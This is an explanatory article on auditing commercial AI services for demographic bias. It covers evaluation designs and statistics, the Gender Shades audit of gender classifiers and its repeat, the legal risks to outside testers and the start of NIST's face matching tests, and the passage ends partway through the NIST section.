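# Auditing commercial AI services for demographic bias before release

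## What a bias audit of an AI service measures

A bias audit systematically tests whether an AI system makes more errors for one demographic group than for another, or makes different decisions about their members. Companies sell many such systems as commercial services that transcribe speech, match faces, translate text, generate pictures or judge job applications. Customers usually reach these services through an API, the interface through which their software sends inputs and receives outputs, and a tester can open an account like any other customer. Suppose a tester sends a transcription service 1,000 recordings of people reading sentences from the same list, 500 by men and 500 by women. The tester knows what each speaker read, so they can mark each transcript right or wrong and count the wrong ones for each group. If 20 of the men's transcripts and 40 of the women's contain a mistake,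 the service is 94% accurate overall, but that figure doesn't show that its error rate is twice as high for women as for men.

Reporting results group by group is called disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example of what an average can hide. On a test set with 90 items from group A and 10 from group B, a system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong is 90% accurate.

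### Unequal accuracy and unequal treatment

A bias audit can measure unequal accuracy or unequal treatment. Unequal accuracy means that the service is wrong more often for one group. To measure it, an auditor needs correct answers to compare the outputs with, such as a correct transcript of a recording. Unequal treatment means that the output changes with a person's group when it should not, and an auditor can measure it even when there is no correct answer.

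Speech and face services mostly call for accuracy tests, because a tester can establish what a speaker said or whether two photographs show the same person. Nobody knows which job applicants would have done the job well, so hiring decisions mostly call for treatment tests, in which the tester changes the name on an application and checks whether the decision changes.

A bias audit of a translation service needs to measure both errors and how often the service uses each gender. If an English sentence calls a doctor "she", a masculine noun is an error in a translation into a language with gendered nouns. If the original leaves the doctor's gender open, either form is defensible, and the auditor can only count how often the service uses each one.

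Image generation is harder to classify, because a picture of a man is not a wrong response to a request for a picture of a doctor. Only the mix across hundreds of pictures can be lopsided, and that judgement depends on the auditor's point of comparison, which could be the profession in one country, the world's population or an even split. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a paper on steering image generators towards a chosen mix of people, explicitly makes no claim about which target is correct.

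Whether an audit tests accuracy or treatment also determines what the tester must hold constant. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes a 2016 study of langid.py, a widely used program that identifies the language of a text. The program labelled 13.2% of tweets in African-American English as not English, against 7.6% of tweets in English more typical of white users. Differences in how formal the tweets were might explain part of that gap. An accuracy test doesn't need to rule this out, because the users still got worse service. A treatment test would, because its comparison is meaningful only if the inputs match in everything except the group.

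An AI service can also treat demographic groups differently in the content of its answers. According to *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), recent language models refuse almost no harmless requests, whoever makes them, so an auditor who compares only refusal rates would miss these differences.

### From housing audits to algorithm audits

Auditors of algorithms took their method from economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. The method takes a lot of care. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes in detail a later study of car dealers, in which researchers sent 38 testers to about 150 dealerships in pairs that differed in race or gender. The testers were of similar age and education, wore similar clothes, followed a script and bargained for the same model of car. Dealers' final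 offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed turning the method on internet platforms and set out five forms it could take.

| Audit type | What the auditor does | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm | Companies keep it secret; its behaviour depends on data as well as code |
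| Noninvasive user audit | Asks ordinary users what the platform showed them | Unreliable memories; no random assignment, so causes stay unclear |
| Scraping audit | Sends a platform repeated automated queries | Terms of service and US computer-crime law; no random assignment |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with chosen traits | The same legal risk, and false data enters the platform |
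| Crowdsourced audit | Pays or recruits people to act as testers | Cost; false data if the testers play a part |

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced audit was the most promising, largely for a legal reason. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act restricts unauthorised access to computers. A program that poses as a user could violate it, but a paid person who does the same thing probably would not. An auditor who buys API access is in an easier position than one who scrapes a website, because the company sells automated queries, although its terms may still restrict testing. This kind of audit is called a black-box audit because the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, not the code, model or training data.

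### Three designs

Most audits rest on one of three designs: a labelled test set, counterfactual pairs, or records from real use.

To build a labelled test set, the tester chooses the groups and collects roughly equal numbers of inputs with known right answers from each. The tester then sends the inputs to the service, scores the outputs and counts errors by group. Balance matters because a small group yields too few errors to measure. Balancing the set gets expensive with intersectional subgroups, which combine two or more attributes, such as darker-skinned women. For example, 500 recordings for each combination of two genders and two skin tones means 2,000 recordings.

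A balanced test set can show that a gap exists and roughly how large it is under the conditions of the test, but it can miss gaps that appear under other conditions. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting harms face detection more for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people, so a test on well-lit photographs will miss that disparity. Face identification results will also look too favourable if the test includes only photographs in which an earlier program had already found a face. Finding a gap does not establish its cause. If every person with glasses in the test set also sat in bad light, no analysis of the results can separate the effects of the two. The design also depends on the reference answers being correct, which is a fair assumption for a sentence read from a list but a poor one where the reference answer is an earlier human judgment.

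A counterfactual pair is two inputs that are identical except for a cue to gender or race. The tester sends both to the service, compares the outputs, and repeats this with many such pairs. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, gives the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" and the same sentence with "him" in place of "her". When the inputs are job applications and the cue is a name, the test is called a correspondence audit.

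Because the inputs differ only in the demographic cue, a consistent difference in the outputs must come from that cue. The test therefore gives strong evidence about cause, even when there is no right answer to compare the outputs with. Its scope is narrow, however. Matched résumés usually share a neighbourhood as well as a work history, so the test cannot detect discrimination that works through neighbourhood. *Testing discrimination in practice* concludes that such tests probably understate how much irrelevant characteristics affect real applicants.

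Using a language model to write the pairs creates a newer problem. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, warn that the model may change how qualified the candidate seems while it changes the demographic cue. Their method, developed largely at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, is to write a résumé with no identity in it first and insert the cue in a separate step. If a language model also ranks the résumés, they recommend using one from a different family than the model that writes them, in case a model favours its own style of writing.

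The third design starts from records of what a service did to real people. The analyst attaches a group label to each record, finds out what happened afterwards, and compares the groups. Only this design can establish what disparities a particular set of people experienced. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recounts a 2019 case involving a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for additional care. The algorithm predicted future cost instead of medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted cost well, so a tester who treated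 cost as the correct outcome could easily have passed it.

Real records also have limitations. A lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, so its records don't directly show which rejected applicants would have repaid. Even among approved applicants, comparing default rates can mislead. Suppose a lender predicts the risk of default accurately and approves everyone whose risk is below 10%. If most approved women have a 2% risk and most approved men have an 8% risk, the women will default far less often. The lender applied the same cutoff to everyone, but the difference in default rates makes it look as if women were held to a higher standard.

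### The arithmetic

A group's error rate is the number of errors on that group's inputs divided by the number of those inputs. In the transcription example, the men's rate is 20/500, or 4%, and the women's is 40/500, or 8%. The difference between the rates is 4 percentage points, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 2.

Another 1,000 recordings would give slightly different counts, and the standard error measures how much the difference would typically move. With error rates e₁ and e₂ and group sizes n₁ and n₂, it is

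SE = √[ e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁ + e₂(1 − e₂)/n₂ ]

Here the standard error is √[ 0.04 × 0.96/500 + 0.08 × 0.92/500 ], about 0.015, or 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 1 to 7 points. With 100 recordings per group and the same error rates, the standard error is 3.3 points and the interval runs from about −3 to 11. The tester could then no longer rule out that the service is equally accurate for men and women, so a careful tester works out the sample size beforehand. The formula also assumes that the recordings are independent. Five hundred recordings from 50 speakers provide less information than 500 from 500 speakers, and they require a statistical model that accounts for who is speaking.

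The difference between two groups' error rates can look small even when the ratio is large. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, the false negative rate is 0.01 for women and 0.1 for non-binary people, which is a difference of 9 percentage points and a ratio of ten. The contrast can be sharper when errors are rarer. Error rates of 0.1% and 0.5% differ by less than half a percentage point, and a company could truthfully advertise accuracy of 99.9% and 99.5%, but one group has five times the error rate of the other.

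The gap between groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates can rank disparities differently. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports both measures for statistical models fitted to several public datasets. On a diabetes dataset, the gap between racial groups was 4.6 points and the ratio was 0.58, though the ratio is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.80. On mortgage data, the gap was about twice as wide, at 9.4 points, but the ratio was closer to parity, at 0.90. The measure an auditor leads with can therefore affect how large a disparity appears. US hiring practice often leads with the ratio, which is how the four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates (Raghavan and Kim, 2026). Readers can calculate either measure if an audit reports both selection rates, along with the group sizes.

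The auditor also has to decide which errors to count. If a face identification system controls the door of a workplace, a false positive lets a stranger in and a false negative locks an employee out. Raising the match threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match, reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so a report on only one kind of error may miss a disparity in the other.

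Counterfactual pairs need a different calculation, called McNemar's test, because the two decisions in a pair are not independent. Suppose a tester submits each of 1,000 applications under two names. In 958 pairs the decision is the same, in 30 only the first name gets an interview, and in 12 only the second does. Only the 42 pairs with different decisions provide evidence about which name the service favors. If the name made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, like 42 coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than one time in a hundred.

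An audit of a language model should report which group the changes in output favored, as well as how often the output changed, because many of these models give different answers to the same input. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran identical, invented patient cases through a clinical AI agent ten times each and found that its action differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They also showed that a real demographic effect adds only its square to this background rate. Suppose a service shortlists a candidate on 50% of runs under one name and on 60% under another. Two runs under the same name will disagree 49% of the time, averaged over the two names, and two runs under different names will disagree 50% of the time. The ten-point advantage raises the disagreement rate by only one point, which is hard to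 distinguish from noise. Given enough pairs, counting which name was shortlisted when the results differed would reveal the advantage.

### Where the group labels come from

None of these sums is possible until somebody has put each person in a group, and every way of doing so misses something.

Self-report is usually the best evidence of how people identify, and it matters most when official documents put them in a different category. But it is often unavailable, because the people in an old dataset can't be reached and some people would not want to be in a file that records their race. The categories also vary between countries and over time.

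Correspondence audits usually use names as the demographic cue because they are easy to swap. But a name can also suggest social class or be unfamiliar, and a human recruiter may not notice it at all, so such a test strictly measures the response to the name rather than to the demographic group.

Researchers often have annotators rate the skin type of people in photographs, and many have used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) used an instrument to measure the facial skin colour of 345 volunteers. They compared the readings with the volunteers' photographs and with their Fitzpatrick types from the standard medical questionnaire. Fitzpatrick type correlated more closely with self-reported race than with measured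 skin lightness, and lightness estimated from photographs varied considerably between pictures of the same person. In a simulation where skin lightness alone caused a face recognition system's errors, noisy estimates of lightness could lead an analyst to attribute the errors to race.

Newer work tends to use the ten-tone Monk scale, which *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) presents as a better match for the range of human skin. Raters still have to use their judgment with a finer scale. For *FACET* (2023), a test set for computer vision, three annotators rated each person and could each choose several tones, so the label is a spread of values. *FACET* also records "perceived gender presentation", on the grounds that no one can tell a person's gender from an image, and warns against using skin tone as a proxy for race. In *Skin Deep* (2023), a study of how subjective these ratings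 are, the annotators' own skin tones skewed towards the light end of each scale. The people in generated pictures do not exist and so cannot describe themselves, which means their labels have to come from annotators or from another AI system, such as the skin-tone classifier in *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026).

When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition systems in 2019, it grouped people by country of birth, among other groupings. Country of birth is a matter of record, so no one has to rate faces. But it gives all of a country's ethnic groups one label, and puts the children of emigrants in a different group from relatives who look like them.

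Wrong demographic labels usually make the gap in error rates between groups look smaller. If two groups have true error rates of 2% and 10%, and a random tenth of the people under each label belong to the other group, the tester will measure 2.8% and 9.2%, a gap of 6.4 points instead of the true 8.

### Who can test, and when

Developers have the best access to a system. They know how its parts fit together, can test each part separately, and can run the tests before release, when they can still hold the product back. But they seldom publish their findings, and outsiders have reason to question a company's assessment of its own product.

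A buyer can test a service on cases like its own. When Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was considering models to predict risk in child welfare cases, researchers used the county's past records to compare the models' results by race before any of them went into use.

Regulators can demand access that nobody else gets, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) found little agreement on what an inspection should involve. The law has changed since then. Ragnedda and Ruiu list New York City's compulsory bias audits for some hiring tools and the European Union's assessments for high-risk systems. They worry that these checks come after an institution has decided what the system is for, so an auditor could approve a system that consistently predicts the wrong thing, as the health algorithm did.

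Researchers and journalists carried out most of the well-known audits. Their independence makes them credible, and they sometimes find disparities that the developer never thought to look for. They can test a service before release only if the developer gives them access, so they generally have to wait until it is on sale. By then, its errors may already have harmed people. Sandvig and colleagues wanted governments to make outside audits easier by exempting those in the public interest from computer-crime law and paying for routine third-party testing.

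## The Gender Shades audit of gender classifiers and its repeat

A gender classifier labels a photograph of a face "male" or "female". In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its services as Face++, each offered one in a bundle of face analysis features. None of their documentation gave accuracy figures on a standard test. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) sent the three services portraits of members of parliament. The classifiers were right 87.9 to 93.7% of the time overall, but they misclassified 20.8 to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. A 2018 repeat of the test measured how far the companies had closed the gap.

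### The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

The audit needed a labelled test set with enough darker-skinned women, but existing sets had few. Buolamwini and Gebru rated the skin type of the people in two of them. In IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, about 80% had lighter skin and only 22 people were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a set made for testing gender classifiers, 86% of the some 2,200 people had lighter skin.

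Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments. Parliaments publish these portraits on their websites, usually under permissive licences, and the members are public figures. They looked for countries with many women in parliament and populations near either end of the range of skin colour, and chose Rwanda (75 members), Senegal (149), South Africa (437), Iceland (63), Finland (197) and Sweden (349).

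Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled each person's gender and Fitzpatrick skin type, and a dermatologist then set the definitive skin type. The gender label came from the person's name, title and appearance. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. This coarse grouping reduces the effect of errors in judging skin type from photographs, because a label that is off by one type changes a person's group only if it confuses types III and IV. The final benchmark contained about 270 darker-skinned women, 320 darker-skinned men, 295 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

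Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through the services in April and May 2017.

| Service | Overall accuracy | Error, darker women | Error, darker men | Error, lighter women | Error, lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The rate rose further with the darkest skin. Buolamwini (2019) told a US House committee in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that it reached 47% for women of some skin types, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

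The services' errors were mostly women classified as men. Face++ is the clearest case, since it misclassified a third of the darker-skinned women and almost none of the darker-skinned men. Part of the reason may be where the company set its cutoff. Such a classifier typically computes a score and labels the face "female" on one side of a cutoff and "male" on the other, so moving the cutoff reduces errors on one gender and increases them on the other. None of the three companies let customers move it. But if Face++ used one cutoff for everybody, its placement cannot explain why the error rate was so much higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women, of whom it misclassified only 6.0%.

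### What the error rate counts

"Gender Shades" defines its error rate in a way that doesn't fit its own numbers. It gives the rate as 1 − PPV, where PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of faces labelled female that belong to women. It separately lists a true positive rate (TPR), which normally means the share of women labelled female. Under this definition of the error rate, IBM's 34.7% would mean that about a third of the darker faces its service labelled female belonged to men.

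The Microsoft results, however, suggest that the figure the paper gives as the TPR for women is actually the PPV. The benchmark contains about 566 women and 704 men, and the paper gives error rates of 10.7% and 2.6% for them. If those are the shares of women and men whom Microsoft's service got wrong, it called about 61 women male and 18 men female. Those 79 mistakes are 6.2% of the 1,270 faces, which is close to the published overall error rate of 6.3%. The service would also have labelled about 523 faces female, 505 of them correctly. That is a PPV of about 96.5%, the same figure the paper gives as the TPR.

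The PPV and TPR labels appear to be swapped, judging by the Face++ results. If the published error rates are shares of each gender, the overall Face++ error comes to 9.9%, close to the 10.0% in the paper. If the figures labelled TPR are the true shares of women and men classified correctly, it comes to only 8.7%. The Microsoft total can't distinguish the two readings, because both give nearly the same number of mistakes. The headline figures still hold and mean what most readers would assume, for example that IBM's service classified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women as men.

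### Did poor photographs cause the gap?

The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Nearly all the darker-skinned people came from the African parliaments, so worse photographs could have produced the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the South African portraits separately. These showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members of parliament, and had consistent lighting and pose and a resolution comparable to the European portraits.

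The gap remained among the South African subjects, where Microsoft misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker-skinned women and IBM 33.1%, and neither misclassified any lighter-skinned women. This subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the audit could have missed a true error rate of several percent. Even so, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If Microsoft's true error rate for lighter-skinned women were also 23.8%, its service would classify 27 of them correctly in a row less than once in a thousand tries.

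The South African check rules out differences between the countries' photographs as an explanation, but a single photographer can still expose dark skin badly. Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings often favour lighter skin. Better evidence came a year later, when Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell below 2% on the same benchmark, so the portraits evidently contained enough information for a better classifier.

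Neither result shows that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data. A benchmark drawn from the parliaments of three African and three Nordic countries cannot separate these explanations. It also includes no parliaments from Asia or Latin America.

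### The repeat in August 2018

Raji and Buolamwini retested the three services on the benchmark on 21 August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon, which was promoting its Rekognition service to police forces, and Kairos, a small face recognition company that had publicly responded to the first audit.

| Service | Named in the first audit | Error, darker women, 2017 | Error, darker women, 2018 | Gap between best and worst subgroup, 2018 |
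|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.50% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37% | 31.4 points |

The three companies named in 2018 had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, the worst-served group, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the three named companies a year earlier.

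Public naming probably contributed to the improvement, but it may not have been the only cause. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit in their announcements. But nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement can't be compared with that of the named companies. IBM had also started early. One of its executives told MIT News in 2018 that the company had spent eight or nine months on its new model, which was not specifically a response to the paper, though IBM had checked it against the questions Buolamwini raised.

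The repeat also left out any face that a service failed to detect, so a service that missed many darker faces could have looked better than it was. This omission matters because Buolamwini founded her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, after face analysis software failed to detect her own face until she put on a white mask.

### Posing as a developer and warning the companies

Raji and Buolamwini describe the Gender Shades design as a variant of the sock puppet audit, which they call the "carrier puppet". The auditor poses as a software developer who has bought access to an API and might build it into a product. The API's errors would reach the developer's customers through that product, so the developer carries the bias to people who never see the API. The auditor uses the service as its seller intends and sees the model's outputs without another company's app in between. However,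 the test cannot show what any finished product does with those outputs. A photo library and a shop that counts its female visitors could use the same classifier with very different consequences.

The researchers borrowed their method of publication from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker before they tell the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent Microsoft, IBM and Megvii the paper with the companies' names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at an academic conference two weeks later. By then IBM had supplied results for an updated service, and Buolamwini published these alongside the original findings. Raji and Buolamwini propose the name "coordinated bias disclosure" for the procedure. They also argue for naming several competitors at once, because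 each then has a reason not to be the last to fix its product.

### The legal risk to outside testers

Testers who need fake accounts, which many websites forbid, run a greater legal risk than those who buy API access. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, who led the 2014 paper on auditing algorithms, joined other researchers and a journalism organisation in suing the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In its March 2020 opinion in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered the plans of two remaining plaintiffs, the computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove. They wanted to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on hiring websites to see whether race or gender affected how the sites ranked candidates. They intended to label every posting as fake and pay any fees, but the plan would still have broken the sites' terms.

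The government argued that the two faced no credible threat of prosecution. The judge disagreed, partly because a senior Justice Department official had testified that such a prosecution was not "impossible". The judge then held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case as moot.

The ruling in *Sandvig v. Barr* gives auditors only limited protection. The ACLU of D.C. describes it as a victory for its clients but only one judge's opinion. In 2021, the US Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, which further reduced the criminal risk. However, according to DisputeSoft's *Studying Algorithmic Bias Using Fake Online Accounts Does Not Violate the CFAA*, website owners can still bring civil suits against testers for breaking a site's terms.

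Copyright law creates a separate problem because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Jonathan Weiss petitioned in the 2024 round for an exemption that would let researchers bypass controls on generative AI platforms to study bias and share their methods. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress adopted all her recommendations.

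Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports Perlmutter's reasoning that the obstacles researchers described came from the platforms' control over their own services, not from section 1201, and that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with them. This reasoning has some merit, since a platform can close a tester's account whatever copyright law allows. But the same rule (Federal Register, 2024) renewed an exemption for good-faith security research, so someone who bypasses a digital lock to look for a security flaw has a protection that someone looking for bias lacks.

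### Amazon's objections

Soon after the repeat was published, Matt Wood, then general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), argued in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Facial analysis guesses attributes such as gender or whether someone is smiling. Facial recognition, which police forces use, compares faces to find a match and relies on different technology and training data. In *Note to Press* (2019), the US technology policy think tank ITIF accused journalists of conflating the two.

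The distinction is sound, because a gender classification error rate is weak evidence of how often a face search would pick out the wrong person. Raji and Buolamwini had encouraged the confusion by writing of "commercial facial recognition products". But they measured gender classification correctly, and Amazon sold that feature. In April 2019 a group of researchers defended them in an open letter. According to DevClass, the letter said that the two had not claimed to measure the accuracy of facial recognition and had wanted to show the need for testing by intersectional subgroup. The Star's *Amazon schooled on AI facial technology by Turing Award winner* (2019) reported that the 26 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. NIST's tests later that year also found demographic differences in many face matching algorithms.

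Wood also complained that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold, and cited Amazon's recommendation that police act only on results with at least 99% confidence. That recommendation was for face matching, so it doesn't apply to a test of gender classification. But he was right that thresholds matter, as IBM's results show. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own reconstruction of the benchmark, counting only answers with confidence above 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and measured 16.97%.

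Neither figure is wrong, but IBM's covers only the faces its service classified with high confidence. In the first audit, the service's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold would probably discard more of the darker-skinned women's results. A company that reports accuracy only for results above a confidence threshold should also report what share of each group falls below it. Otherwise a service could appear equally accurate for everyone while returning far fewer results for one group.

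Finally, Wood argued that the test used an old version of Rekognition, which Amazon had improved in November 2018. Amazon had tested the new version on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification. The post doesn't include error rates or break the results down by skin type. Still, the next outside test supported Amazon's claim that it had improved Rekognition.

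### Improvement on the audited task

Raji, Gebru and colleagues ran that test in *Saving Face* (2020). They assembled photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four subgroups, with ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person. In October 2019 they ran the photographs through gender classifiers from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. No one had publicly audited Clarifai's gender classifier before. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served subgroups.

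| Service | Gender | Age | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 8.02 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 9.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 3.00 |

In gender classification, the two previously audited companies had almost closed the gap, while Clarifai's gap was nearly as large as Microsoft's had been in 2017. In age estimation, with estimates counted as correct within an eight-year margin, Microsoft and Amazon were both about 29 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the best-served subgroup. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the task and groups that the auditor examined.

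The results are consistent with that suggestion but don't prove it. Nobody had measured the gap on age before the first audit, so Microsoft and Amazon may have narrowed it too. The test also covered only 20 people per subgroup, and an auditor learns much less from twenty pictures of one celebrity than from pictures of twenty people. Some of the ages used as correct answers may be wrong, because the researchers calculated them from each celebrity's date of birth and the date stamped on the uploaded photo. The gaps also didn't all go in the same direction, as Microsoft and Amazon were both worst at detecting smiles on lighter-skinned men.

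The companies may also have tuned their services to the benchmark itself. Buolamwini and Gebru had not given the portraits to any company before the repeat, but the paper describes them well enough for anyone to collect a similar set, as IBM did. Tuning is a less likely explanation for Microsoft's results, because its gender classifier did even better on the celebrity photographs than on the portraits. But the three companies also sold a feature that recognises famous people by name, so they may well have trained on pictures of the same faces.

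*Saving Face* also found that Clarifai and Microsoft differed in the racial makeup of the celebrities they covered, which no accuracy score would have revealed. Clarifai's list of celebrities was 74% white. A list of names that Microsoft had published, which the researchers used to estimate its coverage, was 37% white, 21% Black and 19% Asian.

### The small benchmark and the binary labels

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is small, but it was large enough to support its main finding. With about 270 darker-skinned women and an error rate of 34.7%, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 29 to 40%, far above the rate for lighter-skinned men. The benchmark is too small to give a precise error rate for a service that has nearly closed the gap. Microsoft's 1.5% error rate in 2018 amounts to about four misclassified women, and a few different portraits could have doubled or halved it. Official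 portraits are also easy to classify because people face the camera in decent light. Buolamwini and Gebru expected larger errors on everyday photographs.

A more basic objection is that the services offered only two gender labels, "male" and "female", and the companies didn't explain whether these meant a person's gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same labels so they could score the answers, and said that these leave out transgender identities. The audit therefore gives no error rate for transgender or non-binary people, and for some of them neither label would be right.

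Raji and colleagues take the objection further, arguing that gender classification can do harm even when it is accurate, by reinforcing stereotypes and excluding people who don't fit its categories. They say an audit that pressures companies to perfect the task may therefore help normalize it. Fixing the errors can also harm people. IBM responded to the first audit by building a more varied collection of faces, called Diversity in Faces, from photos uploaded to Flickr. The licences allowed reuse, but neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to the photos being used in a face recognition dataset.

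### Companies withdraw the feature

In her May 2019 testimony, Buolamwini went beyond accuracy and asked Congress to halt police use of face recognition until there were rules for it. A year later, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, the companies acted without waiting for a law. IBM left the face recognition market and shut down its API. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face matching for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until Congress regulated it.

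Those decisions mainly concerned identifying people. In June 2022, Microsoft addressed gender classification by announcing that its Face service would stop inferring gender, age, emotion and several other attributes. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using the features. Microsoft cited the risk that customers would use them to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Accuracy is unlikely to have been the main reason for removing gender classification, since outside tests had found almost no gap between subgroups in Microsoft's classifier since 2018.

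Microsoft still sells face detection, which reports details such as head position and blur, and offers face matching to approved customers. Amazon and Face++ kept the gender feature and still listed it among their services' outputs in 2025. Amazon warned in its documentation that the prediction is based on physical appearance and doesn't indicate a person's gender identity, and advised customers not to use it for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services.

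## NIST's tests of face matching algorithms

Gender Shades tested gender classification. In 2019 NIST, the US government's standards institute, tested face matching and found that many algorithms mistook two different people for the same person 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others. NIST has kept testing since, and demographic gaps remained in its September 2026 results.

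### From two photographs to an answer

Unlike a gender classifier, which needs only one photograph, a face matching algorithm compares two. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the steps. The algorithm finds the face in each photograph, and a neural network converts each face into a list of numbers that should be similar for any two photographs of the same person. The algorithm compares the two lists and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches the match threshold, the system reports a match.

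Vendors choose their own scales for face matching scores. Some run from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*. None is a probability, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the two photographs show the same person. A threshold that works for one version of an algorithm may be wrong for the next.

One-to-one matching compares a new photograph with one stored photograph to check that someone is who they claim to be. One-to-many matching searches a database for a face. In both, a false positive is a match between photographs of different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Who is harmed by an error depends on how the matching is used.

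| Use | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone (one-to-one) | The phone opens for a stranger | The owner has to try again |
| Checking whether a visa applicant has applied under another name (one-to-many) | An honest applicant may face an accusation of fraud | The country may admit someone it had refused |
| Watching a shop for banned customers (one-to-many) | Staff may confront or eject an innocent customer | The shop misses a banned customer |

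The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are in it that return the right person.

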